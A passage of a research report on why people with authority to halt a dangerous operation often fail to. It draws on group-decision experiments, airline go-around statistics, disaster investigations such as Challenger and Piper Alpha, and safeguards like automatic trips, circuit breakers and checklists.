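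The hypothesis doesn't by itself predict whether a threatened group will stop or carry on. Frightened operators may shut down quickly if they have practised an emergency shutdown many times, but they may keep trying to fix a fault if they routinely do so while the plant is running. Staw and colleagues assembled the hypothesis from earlier research on individuals, groups and organisations. Experiments in which hurried groups defer to a leader fit it, but they varied time rather than fear, so using them as support assumes that fear has the same effect.

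Groupthink is a better-known explanation for bad decisions under stress. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the theory in 1972, drawing on case studies of American foreign policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. As Bowman summarises it, groupthink is most likely in a close-knit, isolated and stressed group with a directive leader and poor procedures. Members hide their doubts, wrongly assume that everyone agrees and pressure dissenters. They then examine too few alternatives and make no backup plans. Some later versions of the theory give time pressure a central role.

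Janis's theory of groupthink has done poorly in controlled tests, especially its claim that cohesion is a cause. Matie Flowers found in 1977 that groups with a directive leader proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, as Janis would expect, but that cohesion made no difference. In Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment, members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more, contrary to the theory. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed the research in 1993 and found little support for the full theory.

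Janis's method also made his theory of groupthink look stronger than it was. He already knew how each decision had turned out when he looked for symptoms, and people rarely write case studies of close-knit groups that hide their doubts and happen to be right. He examined some successes for comparison, including the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, but a few selected cases cannot separate the effect of cohesion from the effects of leadership, secrecy or stress.

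Parts of the theory have better support than the whole. A leader who announces a preference early can narrow the discussion. Bowman also cites an experiment in which groups with a norm of criticism gave more weight to information that only one member had, and solved the hidden profile more often. So members of a group that must decide on a halt can be close friends, provided they expect one another to raise objections.

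### When experts choose well in seconds

The psychologist Gary Klein offers the main evidence that people can make good decisions very quickly. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. The commanders said they had seldom compared options. They usually recognised the kind of fire, thought of an action that suited it, briefly imagined how it would work out and gave the order. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making.

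One of his best-known cases is a halt decision. A lieutenant led a crew into a house to fight what looked like a kitchen fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the living room was unusually hot and quiet. He didn't know what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement beneath them. The lieutenant could stop the operation on a vague suspicion because he knew how an ordinary kitchen fire behaves, and because his crew left when he told them to.

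Such interviews are good evidence of how commanders decide but weaker evidence of how often they are right. People remember their successes more easily than their failures, and a commander who withdraws a crew from a building that stays standing may never learn whether the withdrawal was necessary.

In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of intuition, looked for where they disagreed and found that they largely agreed on when to trust an expert's quick judgement. The situation must contain regular cues that indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Firefighting often meets both conditions. Commanders see many fires and soon find out whether their orders worked.

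People deciding whether to halt something in a situation that has never occurred before have no previous cases to learn from. Their confidence may still feel the same as a fire commander's. Petrov reasonably expected a real attack to be large, but there had never been one to test that expectation against.

People can even learn the wrong lesson from experience. An early-warning officer who sees a hundred false alarms may become very good at explaining them away without learning what a real attack would look like. The same could happen to engineers who have repeatedly seen a worrying measurement turn out to be harmless. Simulated emergencies can supply the missing cases, but only if their designers correctly guess what the real danger will look like.

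### What crisis games add

Wargames can put officials and experts in situations nobody has faced. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, 2023) describes a game in which 580 players, working in groups, responded to a crisis between nuclear states. The researchers varied whether each side had a secret way to hack the other's nuclear command system. Players who feared that their own system was vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, though the vulnerability encouraged some to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it. Overconfidence was the greater danger, because players who trusted their ability to disable the enemy's system planned more aggressive attacks.

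Reid Pauly's 2018 study of the records of American Cold War games was similarly reassuring, finding that members of the US strategic elite were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The launch exercises that Blair describes, in which players felt rushed into a decision, are less reassuring. Differences in procedure may explain some of this, since the launch exercises gave one person a few minutes and a list of prepared options, while players in a political game can usually debate what they want to achieve.

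Neither Schneider's team nor Pauly compared the same game under short and long deadlines, so their findings don't isolate the effect of time pressure. Players who don't use nuclear weapons are also leaving the default in place. If their caution extended to any drastic step, a group that had to stop something already under way would sometimes fail to do so.

### How far do these results carry over?

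Most of these experiments used students or online volunteers who had just met. Real duty teams know one another and have defined jobs, which should help. Bowman cites studies in which groups shared more private information when members knew one another or knew who was expert in what. But real teams also have superiors, careers and sometimes their own lives to worry about, which could make members less willing to speak. We therefore can't tell from the participants alone whether a real team would do better or worse than these groups.

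Players in a wargame may have the right expertise, but like missile crews in a simulator, they know the danger isn't real. They may take risks they would refuse in reality, or behave with unusual restraint because colleagues are watching. Officials are better stand-ins than students for questions that depend on professional knowledge, but both are poor stand-ins for studying the effects of fear.

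Experimenters also make groups likely to fail by choosing facts so that the information everyone shares is misleading. In some real emergencies, all the members can see the same fire and have little information to pool. A 33% success rate on a hidden profile therefore doesn't show how often real groups make the right decision about a halt. The difference between groups with shared and scattered information is more likely to carry over, because in any group, a fact that only one person knows is less likely to come up than one that everyone knows.

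The drug and hiring experiments also treat all wrong answers alike. Hurried groups made more mistakes, but we can't tell from the results whether a hurried group would call more false halts or miss more real dangers. If hurrying makes a group keep its first impression, which mistake it makes depends on whether its members believe the alarm at first.

The best-supported finding is that groups often fail to combine information scattered among their members. This has held up across dozens of studies, with different tasks and with money at stake. There is moderate evidence that time pressure makes this worse, from a few experiments on students with conflicting results about when the harm occurs, and from a broader literature in which time pressure usually, but not always, lowers the quality of decisions. There is also good evidence that quick expert judgement depends on practice with informative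 feedback, though applying this to an unprecedented halt is an inference.

Fear could plausibly make a group facing an irreversible decision give its leader more control and miss a danger it could have recognised, but this is untested. An experiment could test part of this by giving groups an activity that continues unless they stop it, dividing the signs of danger among their members, and varying the deadline and the consequences of each error. It could not ethically reproduce the fear of a real catastrophe.

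## Do people who are allowed to stop a dangerous operation stop it?

Unlike volunteers in an experiment, airline crews have dangerous operations to stop. Airlines record the details of most flights, so we can count how often crews with the power to halt a landing use it. No such count exists for rarer disasters, but official investigators have reconstructed some of them almost minute by minute.

### How often pilots abandon an unstable approach

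An approach to a runway is stable if the aircraft is on the right path at the right speed and rate of descent, with its wheels and flaps set, suitable engine power and the checklists finished. The aircraft must meet these criteria by a height the airline fixes in advance, often 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. If it doesn't, or if it later stops meeting them, the approach is unstable. Airline rules then normally require a go-around, in which the pilots add power, climb away and try again. They have little time to discuss it, because an aircraft descending at 1,000 feet a minute reaches the ground 30 seconds after passing 500 feet.

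Flight crews seldom follow the rule to abandon an unstable landing approach. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. Unstable approaches make up 3.5 to 4% of all approaches, so in every 10,000 landing attempts, crews abandon about 11 of the 350 to 400 unstable approaches.

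The latest large count, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022), also found that crews abandoned 3% of unstable approaches. They abandoned 16% of the ones the team classed as egregious. The US study, by regulators and industry, used flight data from 2015 to 2018. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 5% but has no new data. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) reports an increase in the number of unstable approaches that crews continue, but doesn't publish a rate.

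Compliance varies widely between airlines. A couple told Blajev and Curtis, off the record, that their crews go around almost every time the rules require it. If so, the 3% figure reflects how airlines manage the rule as well as how pilots think.

Most of these landings end safely, so continuing an approach breaks the rule but is not necessarily a missed halt. The Civil Aviation Authority estimates that continuing makes an adverse event, usually a hard landing or a tail strike, 80 to 100 times more likely. The notice cites older data in which unstable approaches were a factor in 66% of approach and landing accidents, while IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts* gives 26% for 2016 to 2020. Going around also carries some risk, and pilots' reports indicate that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits.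 When a Jetstar crew abandoned a landing at Sydney in June 2025, both pilots moved the controls at the same time and the crew did some procedures out of order, according to ATSB's *Dual input alert during A321 go-around following long flare and lateral deviation* (2026).

A pilot's own experience can be reassuring even when the risk has increased a hundredfold. If an adverse event followed 1 in 100 unstable approaches, a pilot who continued twenty of them would have an 82% chance of no trouble, as with the twenty nuclear false alarms. A pilot who had no trouble might wrongly conclude that the rule was too strict.

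### Why crews continue

The Flight Safety Foundation's project surveyed 2,340 pilots. Some had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the past five years. The researchers randomly assigned these pilots to describe the last time they had done one or the other, so that the two groups would be similar.

| Pilots' average rating | Recalling a go-around | Recalling a landing from an unstable approach |
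|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable (out of 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Confidence in flying a go-around (out of 6) | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| Expected company support for a go-around (out of 6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Influence of peer or professional pressure to land (out of 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Influence of commercial pressure to land (out of 4) | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Influence of company pressure to land (out of 4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
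| "Should not have made the decision we did" (out of 6) | 1.43 | 4.15 |

Pilots continued mainly because the approach did not seem dangerous. Those who landed reported slightly more pressure from peers and schedules than those who went around, but both groups rated it low. The two groups reported almost the same levels of fatigue and confidence in flying the go-around. The pilots' sense of risk did partly follow the conditions, as those who landed more often had clear weather and less often faced a contaminated runway. But the pilots were relying on memory, and a safe landing can make an approach seem less risky afterwards. Pilots who went around may also remember more danger because it justifies what they did.

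Many pilots also think the rule is too strict. In Aviation Week's *Three Steps to Stabilized Approaches, Part 2*, one pilot explains that he continued while still turning towards the runway because he knew he would be stable by 400 feet. He thinks most pilots ignore the limits because they don't find them credible. Companies may reinforce that view, since fewer than half of the surveyed pilots who had continued said their company reprimanded crews for it.

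Among the randomly assigned pilots who recalled landing, only 46% said the crew had discussed a go-around. In the other cases, the crew apparently never considered the choice together and landed by default. Across the whole survey, 56% of those describing a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13% of those describing a landing. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because someone has to suggest a go-around before it can happen, and we can't infer from it how often a prompt would have changed the outcome.

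### Four failures that investigators reconstructed

In the cases below, the danger was real and stopping would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. The details come mainly from official investigations: a presidential commission on Challenger, Lord Cullen's public inquiry into Piper Alpha, a national commission and the Coast Guard on Deepwater Horizon, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission on Knight Capital.

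| Case | Who could stop | What they knew | What stopping would have cost | How long they took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 27 January 1986 | Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, by advising against launch; NASA's managers | The worst seal damage so far had followed the coldest launch | Another delay, and the displeasure of a major customer | Thiokol objected for about two hours, then withdrew |
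| Piper Alpha, 6 July 1988 | The managers of two connected oil platforms | Piper had exploded and was burning | Lost production and a slow restart | Up to about an hour on one platform |
| Deepwater Horizon, 20 April 2010 | The drilling crew, BP's two site leaders and, under company policy, anyone on the rig | A safety test showed pressure that should not have been there | More delay on a well already about six weeks late and $58 million over budget | Almost two hours passed between the test and the explosion |
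| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | The firm's technical staff and managers | Its system was sending a flood of unintended orders | A brief loss of business | About 45 minutes |

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at the contractor Thiokol told NASA by teleconference that cold could stop the rubber seals in the booster joints from working. They recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far, and the forecast was far colder. One NASA manager said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, which effectively gave Thiokol a veto. Another asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's team left the call for a planned five minutes and stayed off it for about thirty. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering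 hat and put on his management hat. The managers then decided without the engineers and recommended a launch. The next morning, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, testified that contractors usually had to prove a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove it was unsafe. They couldn't, partly because they had looked mostly at flights with seal damage, including one in warm weather. The commission added the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, but the case is still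 much stronger than the one NASA heard.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger launch decision for years, argues that NASA and Thiokol gradually came to accept seal damage because flights with damaged seals kept returning safely. She rejects the idea that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She calls this gradual acceptance the normalization of deviance, a term Blajev and Curtis also apply to pilots who keep landing from unstable approaches.

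The managers of the platforms linked to Piper Alpha had much less time and faced a much more obvious danger. Piper, a North Sea oil platform, shared a pipeline to shore with two others, Claymore and Tartan. After Piper exploded, the other two kept pumping oil, which kept up the pressure in the pipeline and could force oil back into the fire. On Claymore, a colleague repeatedly urged the manager to stop pumping. The manager hoped that Piper's crew would control the fire, and he wanted to consult the company's office in Aberdeen, but the usual communications ran through Piper and the explosion had cut them. Cullen criticised the managers of both platforms for not shutting down sooner.

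The disaster killed 167 people. About twenty minutes after the first explosion, the fire burst a high-pressure gas pipeline beneath Piper. From then on, stopping the oil could do little to save the platform. There may therefore have been less than twenty minutes in which to act, and even an immediate stop might not have prevented the rupture.

On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, the crew had to test whether cement had sealed an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. They lowered the pressure in the well and checked whether it rose again. The drill pipe showed 1,400 pounds per square inch when it should have shown none. A second pipe connected to the same well showed no pressure, and someone suggested that a harmless effect could explain the difference. The crew and BP's site leaders accepted this explanation and declared the test a success. No regulation or industry standard told them how to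 interpret the result.

They then began replacing the heavy fluid that held back the oil and gas. From about nine, pressure rose when it should have been falling, but they didn't recognise the danger until drilling fluid was pouring onto the rig floor some forty minutes later. Within minutes, they tried to close the well. The rig exploded at 9:49, killing eleven people. Anyone aboard was allowed to stop the work, but that helped little while nobody thought the well was flowing.

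After the explosion, officers on the bridge hesitated over who should give the order to disconnect the rig from the well. About seven minutes passed before a crew member pressed the disconnect button, and it didn't work. The Coast Guard criticised the arrangement that passed command between the ship's captain and the drilling manager, depending on what the rig was doing.

Knight Capital, a US stock-trading firm, had installed new software on seven of its order-handling servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened at 9:30, that server ran old code that kept sending orders after it should have stopped. The firm made over four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Before the opening, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted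 on them.

Knight Capital's staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading, although knowing that its orders were wrong was enough reason to disconnect it. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made those servers run the old code too. They had no written procedure for such an emergency.

### The button at Davis station

None of the riders who passed the trapped man at Davis station in February 2026 pressed the stop button, although they had none of Knight's technical problems. According to Perez, the first call for help came only after about twenty minutes.

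The usual explanation is the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when others are present. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like a seizure. Before it ended, 85% of those who believed nobody else could hear it reported it, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. But Perez cites a study of security footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten public conflicts. The two findings are compatible because, if each of five people independently has a 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 84%.

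Davis was therefore unusual. The two riders who pulled at the man may not have noticed the stop button or may not have thought to use it. Others may have thought he was drunk or asleep, since he was soon lying motionless and it was five in the morning. In the July accident, the rider who pressed the stop was just ahead of the person who fell, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). A rider that close was less likely to mistake the accident for something harmless, which may explain the quick response just as well as the publicity campaign does.

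### Which explanations survive a comparison with successful stops?

People in all of these cases had formal permission to stop. Unclear authority still caused delay when they thought the decision belonged to someone else, as on Claymore and on the bridge of the Deepwater Horizon. It explains less about the pilots' behavior, because a captain clearly has the authority to go around and airline rules usually require it.

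The best test of the burden of proof comes from Challenger. Earlier on the day of the teleconference, NASA had called off a launch of the same shuttle, under the same schedule pressure, because the crosswind at the emergency runway exceeded a written limit. Nobody had to prove that the wind would cause a crash. The seals had no such limit, and the engineers were trying to introduce one the night before a launch. Naval pilots in the 1970s reversed the burden for landings. According to FlightGlobal, they treated every approach as a go-around unless everything looked right in the final moments.

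But a written limit isn't enough, because airline crews have one and ignore it about 97% of the time. Pilots enforce the limit on themselves, often without believing in it, whereas a launch team has many people checking whether the conditions are met. Air Canada's *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)* reports a 74% drop in landings from unstable approaches after the airline adopted rules meant to be more realistic, though part of the drop may come from a looser definition of when a crew must go around.

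The consequences of stopping unnecessarily seem to have mattered at Thiokol, which risked offending a customer, and on Claymore, where a shutdown would have been expensive. But those consequences can't explain every case. A go-around takes a few minutes and some fuel, and most pilots expect their company to support one, yet they still rarely choose it. Knight would have lost far less by disconnecting for an hour than it lost in each minute of trading.

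The evidence that people fail to stop because they are waiting for someone senior is similarly mixed. Waiting delayed the shutdown on Claymore, but at Thiokol the senior people were already on the call, and they overturned the engineers' objection. Blajev and Curtis found that pilots who continued were more likely to say that the cockpit's authority structure had inhibited them, but that crews actually challenged authority about equally often whether they landed or went around. An outsider with clear authority can help. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team found that air traffic controllers ordered about 30% of all go-arounds, most often because another aircraft or a vehicle was on the runway.

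In every one of the professional cases, people were committed to a plan, but people with such a commitment sometimes do stop successfully. Six weeks before the April disaster, gas and fluid entered the same BP well, and the Deepwater Horizon's crew shut it in. They took about half an hour to notice the problem, and stopping was expensive because the drill pipe stuck and they had to drill around it. They were behind schedule then too. In April, unlike on the earlier occasion, they had already accepted a test result as evidence that the well was sealed, which gave them a reason to discount later signs of trouble.

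The evidence therefore best supports failure to recognise the danger as the reason people don't use their authority to stop. Pilots who landed and pilots who went around differed by far the most in whether they recognised the danger, and the explanation also fits Deepwater Horizon and probably Davis. It does not fit Boisjoly and his colleagues, who recognised the danger and lost the argument, or the man on Claymore who kept asking his manager to shut down. In groups like theirs, the obstacle was getting the people with authority to act on a danger someone else had seen.

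The evidence for the other causes is weaker because investigators, like Janis in his case studies of groupthink, start with failures and already know the outcome. Finding schedule pressure in nine of ten failures to stop would explain nothing if the same pressure was present in nine of ten successful stops. The pilot survey at least compares people who stopped with people who didn't. But unstable approaches are usually survivable, so the 3% figure measures how often crews obey a precautionary rule, not how often they would stop if they believed they were about to crash.

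Successful halts are also harder to identify because people may never learn whether stopping was necessary, as when a fire commander withdraws a crew. If Thiokol had kept to its recommendation against launching in the cold, Challenger would probably have flown on a warmer day and returned safely, and the delay might have looked unnecessary.

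## Which organisational safeguards make a halt more reliable?

People with the authority to stop often carry on because they don't recognise the danger, or because the person who does can't persuade a superior. Organisations can reduce both problems by deciding more in advance and making it easier to object. Each safeguard has a drawback, most often false halts.

### Triggers and automatic trips

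A trigger fixed in advance helps only if someone acts on it, and most airline crews on unstable approaches ignore the rule to abandon the landing. An automatic shutdown does not depend on anyone acting.

In a typical nuclear reactor, sensors track quantities such as pressure and temperature. If readings cross a limit, the protection system cuts the current that holds up the control rods, which fall into the core and stop the chain reaction. Engineers call a sudden shutdown a scram. *Operating Reactor Scram Trending*, a page from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, counts both manual and automatic scrams.

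Many systems shut down only when at least two of four sensors detect danger, so that one faulty sensor can't cause a shutdown. If each sensor were wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, such a system would miss about 4 in a million real dangers and shut down unnecessarily in about 6 of every 10,000 safe cases.

Duplicated safety equipment can fail together from a common cause. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* estimates, from plant records for 1984 to 1995, that one common design would fail to shut down the reactor in 2.2 of every 100,000 demands. About 95% of that risk comes from common-cause failures. The largest contributor is the failure of two circuit cards, one in each half of a duplicated system. In 1989, maintenance work disabled both cards at a plant that was already shut down. Having an operator who can shut down the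 reactor by hand lowers the estimate to 0.55 in 100,000, mainly because the manual signal bypasses those cards. These figures come from a model built on the failure rates of individual parts, but a similar failure has happened. In February 1983, both trip breakers stuck at the Salem plant in New Jersey, and operators shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute.

*Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally by the trade site NukeWorker, lists 779 scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) in the United States since 2011. Scrams are expensive, with reactors taking about 11 days on average to return to full power over the last five years. Operators started 315 of the 779, so they do use their authority to shut reactors down, although the tally can't show how often they should have used it and didn't.

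Stock exchanges have automatic trips too. US exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. They halt it again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that this kind of rule stopped trading only once between 1988 and the start of 2020, then four times in ten days as the pandemic began.

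*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges, concludes that the circuit-breaker rule worked as intended and seemed to calm the market. Automatic messages promptly halted more than 9,000 securities. But the Chicago futures exchange learned of each halt on a conference call and manually stopped trading about a minute later, after some 4,400 more contracts had traded.

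The exchanges were reviewing their own rule, and prices might have steadied without it. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues argue in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) that circuit breakers can cause the panic they are meant to stop. Traders who fear being locked in sell faster as prices near the limit, which makes a halt more likely. The economists found signs of this "magnet effect" in futures trading. But the World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade group, studied the March 2020 halts and found that traders tended to hold back just before them.

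Setting a trigger too tightly can make it useless. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker with a 5% limit, then quickly abolished it after the market reached that limit on two of the first four days. According to *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, the halts failed to stabilise prices and delayed their adjustment to news.

A limit can also become too tight as conditions change. South Korea suspends trading for 20 minutes when its main index, the KOSPI, falls 8% and stays there for a minute, according to UA.News' *Trading halted in South Korea after KOSPI fell more than 8%* (2026). India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker as South Korean Markets Reel* (2026) reported that the halt on 7 July 2026 was the sixth that year and the twelfth ever. Malay Mail's *South Korea’s Kospi plunges 8pc, triggering circuit breaker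 amid West Asia tensions* (2026) reported a seventh halt six days later. More than half of all KOSPI halts had therefore come in about half a year. Chen recommends setting the limit in proportion to a market's normal volatility and looking for direct evidence that trading has broken down.

### Defaults that stop the activity

A train with a dead-man's handle runs only while the driver holds the handle. If the driver collapses and lets go, the brakes apply without the driver having to decide to stop.

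A dead-man's device, which halts a machine unless a person keeps signalling, fails if the person can give the signal without being alert. In January 2003 a driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, south of Sydney. The weight of his legs apparently held down the dead-man's pedal, and the train entered a curve at almost twice the speed limit. He and six passengers died. The guard had an emergency brake but didn't use it. Some trains instead require the driver to press a button at intervals, but drivers can come to do that out of habit.

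Similar defaults can cover broken equipment and lost messages. Perez explains that in a common design for chemical plants, a loss of power or signal moves the process towards its safe state. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway warned drivers of an obstruction with small explosive charges on the rails. Under the railway's rule book, a driver who set one off had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

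A group can make permission to continue an activity expire unless its members renew it. Under a tight deadline, this rule misses few real dangers but causes many false halts, as calculated earlier. It therefore suits activities that are easy to restart, or groups with plenty of time to vote. It also needs some protection against members renewing permission out of habit.

Regulators can apply the same default after a halt. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, Europe on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The US order set no end date, so disagreement or delay kept the aircraft on the ground until regulators lifted the order in November 2020. Even then, each aircraft needed specified repairs before it could fly.

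### Authority for the person nearest the hazard

On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker who notices a problem can pull a cord. This turns on a light and summons a team leader, and the line usually stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station. A 1992 Harvard Business School case study reported that workers at Toyota's Kentucky plant each pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line.

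A needless pull causes only a short delay, so workers can report a doubt without being sure of it. Frequent use also makes pulling the cord routine, so it takes no courage. Toyota's reputation for quality is consistent with the cord helping, but the company did many other things differently at the same time.

Ken Hillman and colleagues (2005) tested a similar idea more rigorously in 23 Australian hospitals. They randomly chose 12 to let any member of staff summon an emergency team when a patient's pulse, breathing or other signs crossed a set limit. Staff at those hospitals made almost three times as many emergency calls as staff at the others, but the two groups had similar combined rates of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. Even with a clear trigger and permission to act on it, staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the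 criteria and later went to intensive care.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

Toyota can give every worker a cord to stop the line because it is safe to leave a car half-built. Chemicals in a plant may keep reacting, so operators must shut the plant down in sequence. For instance, they might need to cut off the supply of one chemical while keeping the cooling on.

A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after an emergency shutdown because its fuel continues to give off heat. At Fukushima in March 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

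Even a parked train can be dangerous. In July 2013, a locomotive caught fire on an oil train that an engineer had left on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters followed railway instructions and shut the locomotive down, which cut off the air supply to the brakes. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without the air brakes. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the explosions and fire killed 47 people.

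On a railway, the danger also spreads to other trains. Under the 1898 rules, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying charges to warn the next driver. Today, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who can continue to a platform where people can get off safely. This design depends on someone answering the alarm. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled train pulled the alarm and began climbing out onto the track after seeing little or no response. About 100 people escaped from a train in a similar way at Clapham Common in 2023.

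False alarms delay other trains as well. Perez reports that one British operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

These dangers affect who should give the order. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California adopted a rule that lets any refinery employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge order one. A bill in the California Legislature divides authority the same way and includes contractors' employees. This lets someone who understands the shutdown sequence choose how to stop, but a recommendation can go unheeded, as repeated pleas to stop pumping did on the Claymore oil platform.

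An organisation can reduce that risk by preparing a stop that is safe at any moment and letting anyone start it. If that is impossible, it can require the operator to answer a recommendation to halt within a fixed time, with the staged shutdown beginning if no answer comes. On a network, whoever stops one part must also be able to reach the controller of the rest.

### Getting people to object, and to listen

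In December 1978 a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. Two of his crew mentioned the falling fuel level but never insisted that he land. The engines ran out of fuel and ten people died. Accidents like this led airlines to develop crew resource management, training that teaches captains to invite objections and junior officers to press their own in stages, from a question to a direct demand.

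Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 28 evaluations of this training in 2006. Trainees generally liked it and often changed their attitudes or behaviour, but the reviewers couldn't establish whether it made flying safer. Such an effect is hard to measure because accidents are rare and airlines introduced the training alongside many other improvements. Short courses may have little effect. In a 2016 experiment by Daniel Raemer and colleagues, practising anaesthetists who had attended a workshop on speaking up were no more likely than others to do so in a simulated operation.

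Fear of punishment can keep people quiet even when they know how to object. Researchers who studied US aircraft carriers describe a sailor who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders diverted the aircraft already in the air until the crew found the tool, and formally commended the sailor the next day. Everyone aboard could see that he was commended for reporting his own mistake, even though it caused an expensive halt.

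Legal protection is narrower because it protects a worker who refuses a dangerous task but doesn't require the plant to stop. In 1974, two workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen through which a colleague had recently fallen to his death. The company sent them home without pay and reprimanded them. In 1980, the US Supreme Court upheld the rule protecting such refusals. Legal protection also doesn't help people who see no danger, such as most pilots who continue an unstable approach.

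A group can also assign someone to argue against its plan. This may expose weak reasoning, but everyone knows the devil's advocate is playing a part. In a 2002 experiment, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that genuine disagreement did more than assigned dissent to stop groups from looking only for evidence that supported their preference. In 2006, Schulz-Hardt and others gave a hidden-profile task to 135 groups of three. Groups whose members disagreed at the start solved it more often than groups that agreed on a wrong answer, even when nobody began with the right one. A leader who wants objections should therefore seek out people who already have them, though genuine dissent can still fail, as it did at Thiokol.

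### Checklists and drills

People in a crisis may also recognise the danger but forget what to do. Alexander Arriaga and colleagues (2013) tested crisis checklists with 17 operating-room teams in 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team had checklists in a randomly assigned half of its emergencies and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 6% of the critical steps with checklists and 23% without them, and every team did better with checklists.

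The trial took place in a simulator and measured missed steps, so the effect on patients is less certain. Results from another checklist, which surgical teams use during every operation, are a reason for caution. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% at the eight hospitals that first tried it. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted it, deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A checklist also covers only emergencies that someone has foreseen. Knight Capital's staff might have benefited from a checklist that began with disconnecting the system.

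Unannounced drills show whether people respond when they aren't expecting a test. In 2015, according to leaked results, undercover testers got banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners would probably have done much better in an announced test. But a surprise test can measure performance without improving it, and people may mistake it for a real emergency, as happened in Hawaii.

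### What false alarms do to trust

Most alarms for a rare danger will be false even if the detector is good. Suppose the danger is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and the detector is wrong 1% of the time whether there is danger or not. Then only about 9% of its alarms will be real.

Hospital monitors can be much less accurate than that. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 intensive-care beds in 31 days. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. Other researchers have found that nurses respond more slowly after a run of alarms that needed no action. People also miss rare things more often. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

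People can also learn a plausible but wrong explanation for frequent alarms. When high-pressure alarms sounded at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators attributed the pressure to a familiar problem with condensed liquid in the pipes. The actual cause was a toxic chemical, which escaped and killed four workers.

People may disable an automatic safeguard to solve a real problem, such as false alarms, and in doing so remove protection against a worse one. A technician from the Deepwater Horizon testified that managers had kept the rig's general alarm from sounding automatically because they didn't want false alarms to wake people at night. On Piper Alpha, the crew had switched the fire pumps to manual to protect divers from the water intakes, and after the explosion nobody could reach the controls.

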